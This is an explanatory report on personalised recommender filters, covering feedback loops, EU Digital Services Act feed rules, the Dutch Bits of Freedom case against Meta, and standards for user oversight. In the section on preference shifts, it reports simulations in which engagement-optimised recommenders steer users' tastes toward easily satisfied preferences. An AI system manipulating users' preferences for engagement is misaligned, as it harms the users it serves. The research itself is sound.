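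This is evidence against a feed that locks onto one subject. It doesn't rule out weaker feedback, because the histories don't show what the same people would have watched with a different filter. A topic could also disappear from a feed that stayed varied overall.

### When interest feeds on itself

The formal cycle in the first section comes from *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019). Unlike the simulated users above, the user in this model can become more or less interested in something by seeing it. The paper calls an interest degenerate if it can move arbitrarily far from where it started.

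In the simplest case, the filter keeps showing one item, and the user's interest in it, μ, changes after each exposure:

μₜ₊₁ = (1 + *k*)μₜ + *b*.

Here *k* measures how strongly interest reinforces itself, and *b* is a constant push in one direction. If *k* is positive, interest moves exponentially away from −*b*/*k* unless it starts exactly there. If *k* is between −2 and 0, interest settles at that value. With *b* at 0, an interest of 1 grows to about 2.6 after ten exposures if *k* is 0.1, and shrinks to about 0.35 if *k* is −0.1, as it might for someone who tires of a song.

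The gardening example follows the same equation. Raising the ratio to the power 1.5 multiplies its logarithm by 1.5, so *k* is 0.5. In that example the runaway change is in the contents of the feed, whereas here it is in the user's own interest.

People don't react identically every time, so Jiang and colleagues also proved results for interests that change partly at random. They distinguish two kinds of runaway:

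- **Weak degeneracy** means that interest keeps reaching new extremes but may come back in between. It happens if there is some level above which interest always has a chance of rising further and below which it always has a chance of falling further.
- **Strong degeneracy** means that interest goes to one extreme and stays there. It also requires a limit on how much one exposure can change interest, and an average change that keeps pushing very high interests up and very low ones down.

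Even an interest that tends to return to normal can become weakly degenerate, provided that large random swings are always possible. Strong degeneracy is closer to what people fear from a feed, and it depends on whether exposure strengthens a user's already strong interest or weakens it.

The researchers then simulated a user with several recommenders, each of which chose five items at a time from 100. All but a purely random one soon concentrated on five items. The recommender that knew the user's interests exactly caused runaway faster than those that had to learn them, so better predictions can make this problem worse.

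A little random exploration made interests escalate faster, because it helped the recommender find the items whose appeal grew most quickly, but more exploration slowed the escalation. Exploration that helps a filter find items it has missed may therefore do little to stop an interest from escalating.

The most reliable remedy was to keep adding new items, at a steady rate or faster, so that the recommender didn't have to repeat any item indefinitely. On a social media feed, new posts may not be enough, because an "item" in the model can also be a category. If a user's interest in gardening is escalating, a daily supply of new gardening posts doesn't help.

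### Whether a filter can gain by changing what people want

In the simulations by Jiang and colleagues, most recommenders caused runaway interests by following them. A filter that optimises for long-term engagement could also have an incentive to change users' interests. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, point out that some preferences are easier to satisfy than others, perhaps because more content is available for them. A filter that can move people towards those preferences will get more engagement later. Software that learns by trial and error which choices increase long-term engagement can find this strategy without anyone intending it.

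One demonstration used simulated users whose tastes drifted towards whatever they expected the feed to offer. Each user's taste was a point on a circle, and users in two regions of the circle chose more predictably, which made them easier to engage. A filter trained for long-term engagement drove users into one small region. A filter that considered only the next choice did the same to a lesser degree.

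The researchers then scored the items each user had chosen against three sets of preferences: those the user held at the time, those they started with, and those they would have developed if the recommendations had been random.

| Standard used to score the items | Short-sighted filter | Long-term filter | Long-term filter with a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
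| Original preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Preferences after random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The long-term filter was the best of the three by users' preferences at the time and the worst by their initial preferences. The version in the last column lost some engagement because its training also rewarded it for doing well by the other two standards.

Carroll and colleagues chose a setting in which the incentive would have an effect, and they acknowledge that real settings may differ. Their simulation shows that the problem is possible and that engagement figures would not reveal it, but it can't show how common the problem is.

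They also propose a way for developers to anticipate such shifts before releasing a filter. A model learns from past interactions how users' preferences seem to change, then simulates how the same users' preferences would change under the new filter. In tests on simulated users, it predicted shifts almost as well as a method that was given the true rules by which their preferences changed. With real people, a developer could not check the predictions against true preferences and would have to assume how choices relate to preferences.

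### What is known about the size of the effect

Carroll and colleagues cite earlier work in which changing what people were shown affected their behaviour, mood, beliefs and preferences. But they wrote in 2022 that no one had yet measured in practice how much preferences were influenced in undesirable or manipulative ways. Field studies have mostly examined related effects, with mixed results.

One study of MovieLens, a film recommendation site, found that the range of films people were shown and chose became narrower over time. Rakova and Chowdhury report that people who followed the recommendations were exposed to slightly more diverse films than people who ignored them. Some of the narrowing might therefore have happened without the recommender. However, they object that this comparison left out everyone who followed the recommendations only some of the time.

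Jiang and colleagues review similarly conflicting findings in research on news. A study of Facebook found that people's own choices did more than the algorithm to create echo chambers. Another study linked online services both to greater political distance between users and to more exposure to the side they liked less. Several others found evidence against filter bubbles in online news.

*Improving social media for democratic discourse* (Cheng, Farzmahdi and colleagues, 2026) describes a review of 496 articles on digital media and democracy that also found mixed results. Digital media were associated with more political participation in some contexts and with less trust and more polarisation in others. But digital media include far more than personal filters, and Stray and colleagues note that a recommender's effects are hard to separate from what people create, watch and share across several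 platforms.

These studies measure exposure, choices or political outcomes, but none measures how much a filter changes what a person wants to see. An experiment could do so by randomly assigning people to different filters and asking them all to rate the same unfiltered items before using the filter, afterwards and again some months later. Differences in these ratings would suggest that tastes had changed, whereas differences in clicks could simply reflect what each filter showed.

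### When users act to influence the filter

In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) tested whether people change their behaviour because they think a filter is learning from it. They built a music player and analysed how 657 people used it over two five-minute sessions. The songs were always random, so any difference between groups had to come from what the researchers had told them.

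Half the participants expected personal recommendations at the end, and the rest believed the study was about the general population's tastes. Before the second session, the researchers told one group that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, told another that it would give more weight to listening time, and gave a third no information.

People who had heard that likes and dislikes mattered rated 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 for those who had heard that listening time mattered. The group given no information was in between. Those who expected personal recommendations rated 3.6 more songs than those who didn't, skipped about three more within the first five seconds, and spent less time on each song. They seem to have given up some listening to give the algorithm more information.

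Some participants may have done what they thought the researchers wanted, but this wouldn't easily explain why people who had heard only about listening time pressed "like" and "dislike" less often than people who had heard nothing.

Telling people that listening time mattered did not significantly change how long they listened. It may have made them vary their listening time more from song to song, but that result was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. People apparently find it easier to use a button strategically than to control their attention.

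*Beyond Explicit and Implicit* reports similar behaviour in interviews with 34 people in China, most of them aged 18 to 25. It uses the term "intentional implicit feedback" for ordinary actions that people perform so that the filter will register them. Twenty participants deliberately ignored or swiped past posts and 19 ran searches to change their feeds, but only four deliberately lingered on a post. One of the four had learned how strongly lingering could affect the feed after finishing a long video and then having to mark related posts "Not interested" several times.

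Twelve participants stopped using an app for a while or switched to another when the feed became repetitive or irrelevant. One wanted to let the system "cool down". Another watched a couple of videos about OpenAI, was then shown many posts about AI, and saw fewer of them after taking a break. A filter can't easily distinguish these absences from ones unrelated to the feed, such as a holiday.

### What strategic behaviour does to the evidence

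A filter that treats every like as enjoyment will misread many likes. In Cen and colleagues' survey, one participant gave a thumbs-up to a song they hated because they wanted more punk music. Others withheld a thumbs-up from songs they enjoyed so that similar ones wouldn't take over. About 47% of participants described strategic behaviour on platforms they used themselves. This figure is approximate because ChatGPT classified the answers in ten sessions and its results varied widely between them.

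The same confusion can mislead a developer. If a new algorithm leads to more likes, users may be enjoying it more, or they may be working harder to correct it. Cen and colleagues warn that data collected under one algorithm may not show how people would behave under another.

Users can also draw wrong conclusions. Masood and colleagues found that TikTok's recommendations did not reflect actions people had just performed. This is compatible with the AutoLike tests, where consistent likes changed a feed over about 100 videos. Signals seem to accumulate, so someone who likes a cat video and sees another one next may be wrong to think the like worked immediately. A user who judges each signal by the next few videos may abandon a method that works or keep using one that doesn't.

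Some people also try to change other people's feeds. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2025) surveyed 100 users of recommendation platforms and found that 32 had interacted with something, or avoided doing so, for this purpose. Activists, for example, have encouraged people to boost the work of creators they believe an algorithm suppresses.

In the paper's mathematical model, such a campaign can help a minority whose tastes the recommender has failed to learn. The boost must be large enough for the recommender to detect the minority's preferences, but not so large that it mistakes the campaigners for members of the minority. In a simulation using Goodreads data, the campaign also improved recommendations for readers with niche tastes, with little loss of overall accuracy. However, such campaigns make it harder for individuals to understand their own filters, because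 some of the "similar users" behind a recommendation may have clicked on things they didn't want.

### The gap between behaviour and considered preference

Even people who never act strategically often do things they would not choose on reflection. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models a platform that wants only to make its users happy but can observe only their engagement. Its users make impulsive choices that conflict with their considered preferences, so they can spend a long time on the platform and get very little from it. Changes to the content that raise engagement can make users happier or less happy, depending on which features change.

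Suppose someone watches 90 of every 100 celebrity clips they see and is later glad to have watched 18 of them. They open 30 of every 100 long articles and are glad to have read 24. A filter that predicts clicks will rank the clips above the articles, 90% to 30%, but a filter that predicts what the user will be glad to have seen will rank the articles higher, 24% to 18%. Runaway feedback would then widen the first filter's gap between clips and articles, because the filter would show more clips and collect more clicks on them.

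Cheng and colleagues propose letting people instruct a feed in ordinary language, so that it follows their conscious goals as well as their habits. They also suggest showing users a summary of what they have engaged with and which topics may be missing. They have not tested either idea. Stray and colleagues list feedback that doesn't rely on behaviour as one of the field's open problems.

Stated preferences also have faults. Kleinberg and colleagues cite a study of online DVD rentals titled *Highbrow films gather dust*, and a feed built only from what people aspire to read might also go unread. In a harder case, Stray and colleagues suppose that a platform can infer that a user has an eating disorder, and the user asks for dieting videos. They ask whether the platform may, or even must, refuse if research indicates that such videos harm people with the disorder.

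A user who wants to check a filter therefore has to decide which of their reactions to judge it by. They will tend to favour the clips while scrolling, but may favour the articles the next morning.

### Judging a filter by standards it may have shaped

Most of the checks in earlier sections depend on the user's present judgement. Suppose that after two years of mostly gardening posts, the user reads 300 hidden items, including many about cycling, and wants none of them. The usual calculation gives 95% confidence that elusion is below 1%. That is correct for the user's present interests, but the result would be the same whether they had tired of cycling on their own or lost interest because the filter never showed it.

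Blind comparisons have the same limit, because they can't remove the filter's influence on the user's taste. Present satisfaction could therefore be very misleading. In a simulation by Carroll and colleagues, the filter that did best by users' preferences at the time had changed those preferences so much that the users' choices had almost no value by their original preferences.

One reply is that every source of information shapes taste. Newspapers, teachers and friends all change what people want to read, and nobody thinks a person should distrust their love of jazz because a friend introduced them to it. Influence alone is indeed no fault, and a filter that kept its users exactly as they were would prevent them from learning anything. There is also no uninfluenced taste to return to. Even the "natural" preferences in the simulation are those of someone who received random recommendations,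 which are an influence too.

But a personal filter's influence is harder to notice and escape than that of most other sources. Everyone who buys a newspaper gets much the same edition, so readers can compare it with a rival and critics can point out what it leaves out. Usually only one person sees a personal feed. An editor may also want readers who are easy to please, but can't adjust the front page for each reader and measure the response within seconds.

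Leaving an old interest behind can also take more work than changing newspapers. Rakova and Chowdhury use the term "barrier-to-exit" for the effort a user must make before a recommender detects that their preferences have changed. One person interviewed for *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* had often searched for the anime series *Haikyuu!!* before moving on to another series. Her feed kept filling with *Haikyuu!!* posts even after she searched for the new one.

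These are differences of degree. A close friend also adapts to the person they are talking to, and a circle of friends can be harder to leave than an app. The reply therefore refutes the claim that a filter does harm whenever it changes someone's taste. It doesn't show that a filter must be working well if its user is satisfied, because the filter may have made the user easier to satisfy.

A user can get some independent evidence of whether their judgements have changed by recording them. They could label 50 varied items today, then label them again after a week and after a year without looking at their earlier answers. The changes after a week show how inconsistent they normally are. If five labels change after a week and 15 after a year, inconsistency alone probably doesn't explain the difference, and the user can look at what the filter showed them during the year.

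The old labels shouldn't overrule the new ones, because the user may have learned something or moved house. They also can't show whether the user's interests or the filter changed first, since a growing interest in gardening would lead the filter to show more of it. Someone who suspects that an old interest in cycling faded because the filter showed too little of it could ask for a month of cycling posts. If the interest returns, the earlier lack of posts may have contributed to its decline, but the new posts could also have created the interest afresh.

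## The right to switch personalisation off

The simplest remedy for a user who distrusts a personalised feed is to switch to a non-profiled one, whose order doesn't depend on a profile of the user. The usual version shows posts from the accounts someone follows, newest first. The user doesn't need to find the filter's mistakes or work out how to correct them. European Union law has required the largest platforms to offer such a feed since 2023, but in 2025 a Dutch court found that Meta had made its version hard to find and that users couldn't keep it switched on.

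### What EU law requires

Three articles of the Digital Services Act (DSA), which the EU adopted in 2022, deal with this choice.

| Article | Who has to comply | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | Online platforms | No interface designs that deceive or manipulate users, or materially impair their ability to decide freely |
| 27 | Online platforms with recommender systems | A plain explanation of the main ranking criteria and of any options for changing them. If there are several options, users must be able to switch at any time, through a control they can easily reach from the section where the ranking happens |
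| 38 | Very large platforms and search engines | At least one option without profiling for each recommender system |

Under the DSA, an online platform stores what its users post and distributes it to the public. A "very large" platform has an average of at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Articles 25 and 27 do not apply to most companies with fewer than 50 staff and a turnover of no more than €10 million. Email is outside the definition, so these articles give nobody a right to switch off a mail filter.

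Article 27 only requires a platform to explain the options it already has and make them easy to reach. Article 38 requires the largest platforms to offer a feed that isn't based on profiling. That feed doesn't have to be chronological. A list of the most popular posts in the country would also qualify, because it involves no prediction about the individual user. The non-profiled feed doesn't have to be the default, and a platform can keep the profile of someone who chooses it.

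The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that platforms may still lawfully "nudge" users towards a feed, as long as this doesn't materially distort their decision. None of the three articles specifies how long a user's choice has to last, and this became the main issue in the Dutch case.

### A setting that reset itself

Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights organisation, complained to the Irish regulator in April 2025 and then sued Meta in Amsterdam. As Golunova (2025) explains in *Dutch court orders Meta to ensure Dutch users’ right*, Facebook and Instagram had a chronological feed but didn't display it prominently, and the personalised feed came back when the user closed the app or moved to another section. According to Fabbri's *Ineffective by design*, Bits of Freedom also complained that people who chose the non-profiled feed got an interface without some essential functions.

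Bits of Freedom sought provisional orders through a fast procedure because the Netherlands was about to hold parliamentary elections. On 2 October 2025 the Amsterdam District Court ruled in its favour. The court reasoned that a user must deliberately select the non-profiled feed, and that opening another section of the app isn't a decision to reverse that choice. It also said that making people choose again every time they open the app causes "choice fatigue". The court therefore held that the resets violated Article 27 and were also manipulative design of the kind Article 25 prohibits.

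It gave Meta two weeks to make two changes for users in the Netherlands:

- Keep the user's choice of feed when they move between sections or close and reopen the app or website.
- Make the non-profiled option directly and easily accessible on the home page of Instagram's Android app, on Facebook's home page, and in the Reels sections of both services.

For each day of non-compliance, Meta would owe Bits of Freedom €100,000, up to a maximum of €5 million.

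Meta argued that any order should lapse after the elections and that the changes would take at least six to twelve months. Fabbri points out that accepting both arguments would have meant Meta never had to comply. On appeal, Meta asked for a suspension until 31 January 2026, saying the changes affected the core of its systems and needed security tests and approval from Apple and Google. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal (2025) suspended the order until 31 December, accepting that a temporary fix would be riskier and save little time. The court announced this on 28 October, the day before the elections, so people voted before the changes arrived.

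Meta says it made the changes on 6 January 2026, about three months after the first ruling. About 4% of Facebook and Instagram users were not due to see them until mid-March, because Meta was still fixing technical problems.

### What the appeal judgment decided

Before the full appeal hearing, Meta withdrew its objections to the finding that it had broken the DSA. EDRi's *Court again rules in favour of Bits of Freedom* (2026), which Bits of Freedom wrote, dates the withdrawal to one working day before the hearing. However, the judgment of 10 March 2026 records that Meta still disagreed with the finding and intended to contest it in separate, full proceedings.

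In the appeal itself, Meta still argued that the matter wasn't urgent, that the two-week deadline had been too short, and that Bits of Freedom hadn't consulted it properly before suing. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal (2026) rejected the arguments about urgency and consultation. It saw no need to rule again on the deadline, since the earlier suspension had already implied that two weeks was unrealistic.

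The court rejected Bits of Freedom's argument that Instagram users might not realise that a small "v" beside the words "For You" led to another feed, because it considered the "v" a familiar symbol for a drop-down menu. It also declined to consider the complaint about missing functions, because Bits of Freedom had not attached a claim to it. The ruling therefore protects a user's choice of feed but doesn't establish that the alternative has to be as good to use.

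In its judgment, the court raised the maximum penalty from €5 million to €10 million and left the daily amount at €100,000. It refused a request for €100 million. MLex's *Meta faces higher penalty cap in Dutch ruling over non-profiled feeds* (2026) correctly describes a higher cap on potential payments. The EDRi article says that the court "increased the penalty to 10 million euros", which sounds like a fine, but the court directly ordered Meta to pay only €4,697 in legal costs.

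Meta may owe daily penalties, which applied from 1 January. A delay until 6 January would cost it roughly half a million euros. If the 4% of users who still had the old design also counted as a failure to comply, the total would have reached the original €5 million maximum on 19 February. The judgment doesn't mention any payment. Bits of Freedom said in August that it was still discussing with Meta whether the company had complied on time (*Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta*, 2026).

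The same article describes how hard it was to check Meta's compliance. Meta introduced the changes in stages and often showed different groups of users different versions of the same screen. When Bits of Freedom's testers saw an unexpected version, they couldn't tell whether it was an experiment, a bug or a failure to comply. They needed months of repeated tests, and help from users, lawyers and technical experts, before concluding that Meta now seemed to be following all the orders. An ordinary user would have had little chance of working this out alone, even though an off switch is much simpler to test than a correction to a ranking.

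Meta has appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court, which will review whether the lower courts applied the law correctly but won't reconsider the facts. The orders cover only the Netherlands, and Meta maintains that the European Commission and European regulators should handle the issue. In an answer to parliament published in Officiële bekendmakingen, its official publications, the Dutch government denied that the ruling had created a stricter national standard, but noted that the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on what the DSA means. Fabbri observes that the Commission has not yet published its own interpretation of Article 27(3).

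### Teenagers in the EU and the US

Article 28 of the Digital Services Act requires platforms to protect minors. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines on the article recommend letting young users reset their recommendations completely and permanently. They also recommend that feedback such as "show me less" should have a direct and lasting effect, and that platforms should give such feedback priority over users' behaviour. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission uses them to assess whether a platform complies with Article 28.

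Unlike an off switch, a reset lets the filter start learning again straight away. It suits someone whose profile is mostly wrong, but if the profile is mostly right, a reset deletes years of useful signals to remove a few mistakes.

In the US, Meta has to offer teenagers a feed without recommendations, among other changes, as part of its settlement of a lawsuit with 52 attorneys general over harm to young people. A federal judge in California approved the settlement on 26 August 2026. PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026) puts the maximum payment at $17.2 billion over ten years.

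Hutchinson (2026) describes Instagram's opt-out in *Instagram implements algorithm opt-out for US teens*. Users aged 13 to 17 can set their home feed, their Reels feed or both to show only accounts they follow, in chronological order. Parents who supervise a teenager's account can make this the default. Teenagers who choose it can still visit the personalised feed. Bell (2026) reports in *US teens, and only teens, can now opt out* that the option was available by 4 December, but only to American teenagers.

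The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US advocacy group, calls the feed the settlement's "most significant lever" against compulsive use but regrets that teenagers have to turn it on themselves. EPIC also notes that Meta can still collect data about what keeps users on the app.

### Australia's proposal

In September 2026 the Australian government began consulting on rules that would let all users switch personalisation off by making a chronological feed their default, as Hutchinson (2026) reported in *Australia moves to enable algorithm opt-outs*. This feed would show only posts from accounts they had chosen to follow. The proposal is part of a planned law on platforms' "digital duty of care".

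Annika Wells, Australia's communications minister, argues that platforms have optimised their feeds for engagement rather than well-being. She has also said that people who like their personalised feed can keep it. Australia's opt-out was still a proposal in late October. Hutchinson (2026), in *Australia’s proposed algorithmic opt-out gets pushback*, reported opposition to it from the American commentator Michael Shellenberger and from Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram.

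### What happens when people switch

Mosseri told Australian journalists that engagement can fall by up to 50% when people switch to a chronological feed, and that their satisfaction drops sharply. He said this happens because companies, brands and publishers fill the feed. Constantin (2026), in *Instagram’s head says engagement falls by half without the algorithm*, replies that lower engagement is what the Australian government wants. Meta earns its money from advertising, so it loses revenue if people spend less time on Instagram, whether or not they are better off.

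The claim about satisfaction is more relevant to users, but it is hard to assess without knowing who was surveyed or what they answered. The point about brands is easier to check with arithmetic. If someone follows 50 friends who each post once a week and ten brands that each post five times a day, the friends contribute about seven posts a day and the brands 50, so brands make up 88% of the feed. A chronological feed rewards frequent posting because every new post goes to the top, although Constantin blames the ranked feed for teaching brands to post so often. Users can at least solve this problem themselves by unfollowing the brands, and they can predict exactly how that will change the feed.

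The largest independent evidence comes from Guess, Malhotra, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* They worked with Meta during the 2020 US election and randomly assigned consenting users, more than 20,000 each on Facebook and Instagram, to keep their usual feed or receive a chronological one for three months. The chronological feed reduced time on Facebook by about a fifth and on Instagram by about a tenth. Both are well below Mosseri's 50%, but his was an upper figure for engagement, which may include likes and comments as well as time.

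The chronological feed contained more political posts and more material from untrustworthy sources, but on Facebook it contained less uncivil language. It made no significant difference to polarisation or political knowledge. Bagchi and colleagues later pointed out that Facebook had taken emergency measures against misinformation around the election, so the algorithmic feed used for comparison probably contained less misinformation than normal.

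Another experiment suggests that switching personalisation off may not undo the influence a filter has already had. Gauthier, Hodler, Widmer and Zhuravskaya (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned American users of X to a personalised or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. People who moved from the chronological feed to the personalised one became more engaged, and some of their political opinions became more conservative. Moving in the opposite direction had no comparable effect, partly because the personalised feed had led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after the switch. Even a feed that shows only followed accounts, without using a profile, may therefore include accounts that an earlier filter helped to choose.

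Both experiments assigned people to a feed at random, which is the best way to measure its effect on an average participant. People who choose to switch off personalisation have a reason to, and they may like the result more than people who were assigned it. The experiments therefore can't show whether the option is worth having for those who want it.

### How few people change a default

Most people keep the settings they are given. In *When and why defaults influence decisions*, Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019) combined 58 experiments and found that defaults had a large average effect, though it varied widely. An effect of that average size would raise the share of people who end up with an option from half to roughly three-quarters when it is made the default.

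Safety settings on social media show the same pattern. Instagram once offered teenagers an optional reminder to take a break, and PBS's *With time limits and stronger age checks, Meta's new rules for kids* reports that very few used it until Meta turned it on by default. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said in 2024 that parents didn't use the controls the company had built for them, according to Fortune's *Instagram makes teen accounts private by default* (2024). Snap's chief executive, Evan Spiegel, told the US Senate in January 2024 that about 400,000 of Snapchat's roughly 20 million American teenage users, or about 2%, had linked their account to a parent's.

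None of these figures measures how many people switch off a personalised feed, and good data on this are scarce. In August 2025 the Commission was looking for outside experts to help it find out how often people use such options. Even with better data, past usage would be a poor guide to demand. On the old Dutch version of Instagram, someone who opened the app ten times a day would have had to select the chronological feed about 300 times a month to keep using it. If they gave up after a week, Meta's records would wrongly suggest that they preferred personalisation.

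Platforms also have a financial reason to care about defaults. Platformer reports that, according to evidence from the attorneys general, Meta estimated that hiding like counts would cost it 1% of its advertising revenue, and then decided against hiding them by default. An optional setting costs a company much less, since few people turn it on. The Australian plan may therefore be stronger than the American settlement because, as Constantin describes it, platforms would have to prompt users to turn the ranking off. A prompt reaches people who would never open the settings menu but, unlike a chronological default, still leaves the decision to them.

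### Why an off switch doesn't correct the filter

Suppose that the 1,000 daily items in the first section's example are posts, and that the accounts the user follows publish 200 of them, including 30 of the 50 relevant ones. If the user switches to a chronological feed of those accounts, they get the following results:

| Feed | Posts read | Relevant posts seen | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
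| Personalised | 60 | 45 | 75% | 90% |
| Chronological, same amount of reading | 60 | 9 | 15% | 18% |
| Chronological, everything | 200 | 30 | 15% | 60% |

Even someone who reads all 200 posts sees fewer relevant ones than before, because the other 20 relevant posts come from accounts they don't follow. The personalised feed in this example is good, and the chronological feed would compare better with a filter that had learned the wrong things. But someone whose only complaint is that the filter hides posts from their housing association would have to give up most of what it gets right to see them.

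Switching personalisation off doesn't correct the user's profile either. The filter's low estimate of the housing association stays in the profile, so the same posts disappear again when the user switches personalisation back on. Because the user can only choose between the whole filter and none of it, the platform can't tell whether they disliked one topic, distrusted the ranking or wanted to spend less time on the app.

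A non-profiled feed is more useful for checking the filter. In the example, suppose the personalised feed shows 30 posts from followed accounts, 27 of them relevant, and hides the other 170, including three that the user would have wanted. A user looking through the chronological feed would find one miss for every 57 hidden posts, compared with one for every 188 among everything the filter hides. They could do this for a day and then switch back. The check can't reveal misses from accounts they don't follow. To prevent the misses it does reveal, the user needs a control that changes the personalised feed itself.

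## What counts as adequate control

A control can work and still be too weak, too obscure or too tiring to use, so judging whether users have enough control requires a standard. The most detailed standard comes from research on people whom organisations appoint to supervise risky AI systems. Competing standards are based on respect for autonomy, user satisfaction, or whether a correction does what the user was told it would do.

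### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, begin with what oversight is for, which they take to be mainly the reduction of risk. They argue that an overseer is effective if and only if they have:

- **Causal power**, the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects.
- **Epistemic access**, sufficient knowledge of their situation, including what the system is doing and what would happen if they intervened.
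- **Self-control**, the ability to decide on any available course of action and follow through.
- **Fitting intentions**, aims that suit the role.

Sterz and colleagues hold that anyone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for the outcome, so effectiveness is moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. All four conditions come in degrees, and they do not specify how much is enough in a given setting.

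Someone supervising their own filter has causal power if some action of theirs would change what they see. A broken stop button gives an overseer only what Sterz and colleagues call a "pseudo-option", and so does a feed slider that shuffles posts at random. Users also lack causal power over any item that no permitted action would let them see. An unattractive option is still real, so someone who can recover a housing association's posts only by switching off personalisation altogether has some causal power.

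Epistemic access doesn't require perfect knowledge. A user who reads a random sample of hidden items may know enough to supervise a filter, but no one can tell from the feed alone how much is missing. The user also has to know which action would help. For example, a user might notice that the association's posts have disappeared but not know whether to follow the association, search for it or edit a profile to bring them back.

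Sterz and colleagues illustrate self-control with a person who oversees a fleet of driverless vehicles and gets so bored that their mind wanders and they miss an error. A bored user who watches a clip they would rather have skipped does more damage, because the filter may count the viewing as interest and show more clips like it.

One example of an overseer with unfitting intentions is a racist who oversees a university admissions system and overrides it when it ranks people of colour highly. The equivalent for a personal filter is harder to identify, because users are entitled to run their own filters for their own purposes.

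### When the overseer is also the person affected

Sterz and colleagues warn about role conflicts, such as a hiring manager who has to pick the best candidates and also guard against unfairness. Everyone who uses a personal filter has a similar conflict, because they want to read something enjoyable tonight but also supervise the filter and want it to still be useful next month. Unlike an employer, a user can't assign the two roles to different people.

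An employer can also train overseers, give them breaks and make them account for their decisions, and Sterz and colleagues expect all three to help. Nobody does this for the owner of a mailbox. But users start with one advantage over appointed overseers, because nobody is better placed to recognise a message they wanted. An appointed overseer may need years of expertise to recognise a wrong diagnosis.

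Reducing risk is also too narrow an aim for a personal filter, because most misses are lost benefits, such as an invitation or a good article. Sterz and colleagues accept that oversight can have other objectives, including autonomy, and see no obvious conflict between these objectives and their four conditions.

The largest difference is in who is harmed by neglect. A worker may get hurt if the person watching a factory robot stops paying attention, whereas a user who stops checking a feed suffers most of the loss themselves, and people are free to be careless about their own reading. This defence of neglect is reasonable only if users have some idea of what they are missing. It is also weaker for email, where neglect can harm the colleague who never gets a reply.

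The four conditions are therefore useful for diagnosing what a user lacks, but they don't settle how much control the user should have.

### A month's exclusion and one article

Trattner describes someone who spends two weeks reading about a serious illness while a friend waits for test results. Suppose the results are reassuring and the reader tells a news feed to exclude the illness for a month, but ten days later reads one article about it. Should the feed start recommending the topic again?

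The four conditions help identify what to investigate. If reading the article cancels the exclusion, the user had less causal power than the control implied. If the screen doesn't show this, they also lack epistemic access. If they opened the article on impulse, self-control is part of the explanation. The conditions don't determine how much weight the filter should give to one article.

*Respect for Human Autonomy in Recommender Systems* (Varshney, 2020) takes two elements of autonomy from medical ethics, liberty (independence from controlling influences) and agency (the capacity for intentional action). Suppose a user excludes a kind of article from their feed and later opens one. The exclusion was a deliberate instruction about future recommendations, while opening the article was a decision to read only that article. The feed can respect both decisions by leaving the exclusion in place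 and letting the user read whatever they choose. Respect for autonomy would also require an easy way to lift the exclusion.

Varshney proposes measuring autonomy with the Index of Autonomous Functioning, a psychological scale. It covers how far people act in line with their own values, take an interest in their own experience and resist control by others. Researchers have already averaged such scores across groups to assess technologies for older adults. But the scale measures a general trait, so one unwanted topic in one feed is unlikely to change a person's score. It might be more useful for comparing large groups who had spent a year or more with different recommenders.

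Varshney also considers recommenders a controlling influence in themselves. Taken strictly, this view would apply even to a filter that followed every instruction, although a good filter can also increase autonomy by leaving people more time for what they care about.

Under a satisfaction standard, the feed was right to bring back the topic of the illness if the user enjoys the next few articles about it, and wrong if the articles revive their anxiety. This standard is practical because a platform can survey millions of people without a theory of what they ought to want. But a user who believes the exclusion is still working may be satisfied on the eleventh day with a feed that has dropped it.

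Hsu and colleagues think fake controls are rarely justified on social media, because people use feeds for many purposes, including news, and one fake setting can't serve them all. A defender of the satisfaction standard could reply that harmless deception is common. Hsu and colleagues themselves mention lift and pedestrian-crossing buttons that only give people a sense of control. But the deception may not work very well on feeds, since their sham slider made little difference to how satisfied people were.

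Under Trattner's standard, an explicit pause or removal should stay in force for its stated duration unless the user deliberately changes it, and reading a related article is not a deliberate change. Trattner also wants platforms to let people suspend one inferred interest without losing the rest of their profile, and to explain what they will show instead. Later behaviour may change the effect of a softer "show less" request, provided that the user knows it will.

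The rule for how long an exclusion lasts matters a lot, even for people who rarely open anything on the excluded topic. Suppose the user has a 5% chance each day of opening something about the illness. If opening one article cancelled the exclusion, the exclusion would have only a 21% chance of lasting 30 days.

A user who changes their mind but forgets to lift a fixed exclusion may miss useful articles. The loss is small with a one-month pause, but an exclusion "until further notice" could hide such articles for years. The feed could reduce this risk by asking after the article whether the user wants the topic back, as long as ignoring the question left the exclusion in place.

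Scope is harder to define than duration. A month ends on a known date, but it is unclear whether "the illness" includes a report on hospital funding or a novelist's memoir. Trattner therefore wants the software to show how it interpreted the request and let the user correct it. The exclusion would cover only unsolicited recommendations, so the user could still search for the topic and see accounts they follow.

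An auditor can test these demands by checking whether an excluded topic returns early, or whether "show less" reduces a topic compared with a suitable baseline. Trattner's standard is the best test of a single correction among those considered here, but a platform could meet much of it by promising little. TikTok, for example, says its topic controls don't eliminate subjects. Keeping every promise about exclusions also wouldn't help a user discover what else the filter was hiding.

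### Supervision as unpaid work

Suppose someone has six filters, covering two mailboxes, three social media feeds and a news app. Reading 20 hidden items a day from each, at five seconds an item, would take ten minutes a day, or about 61 hours a year. Most people won't do this, so a standard that depends on it may protect nobody.

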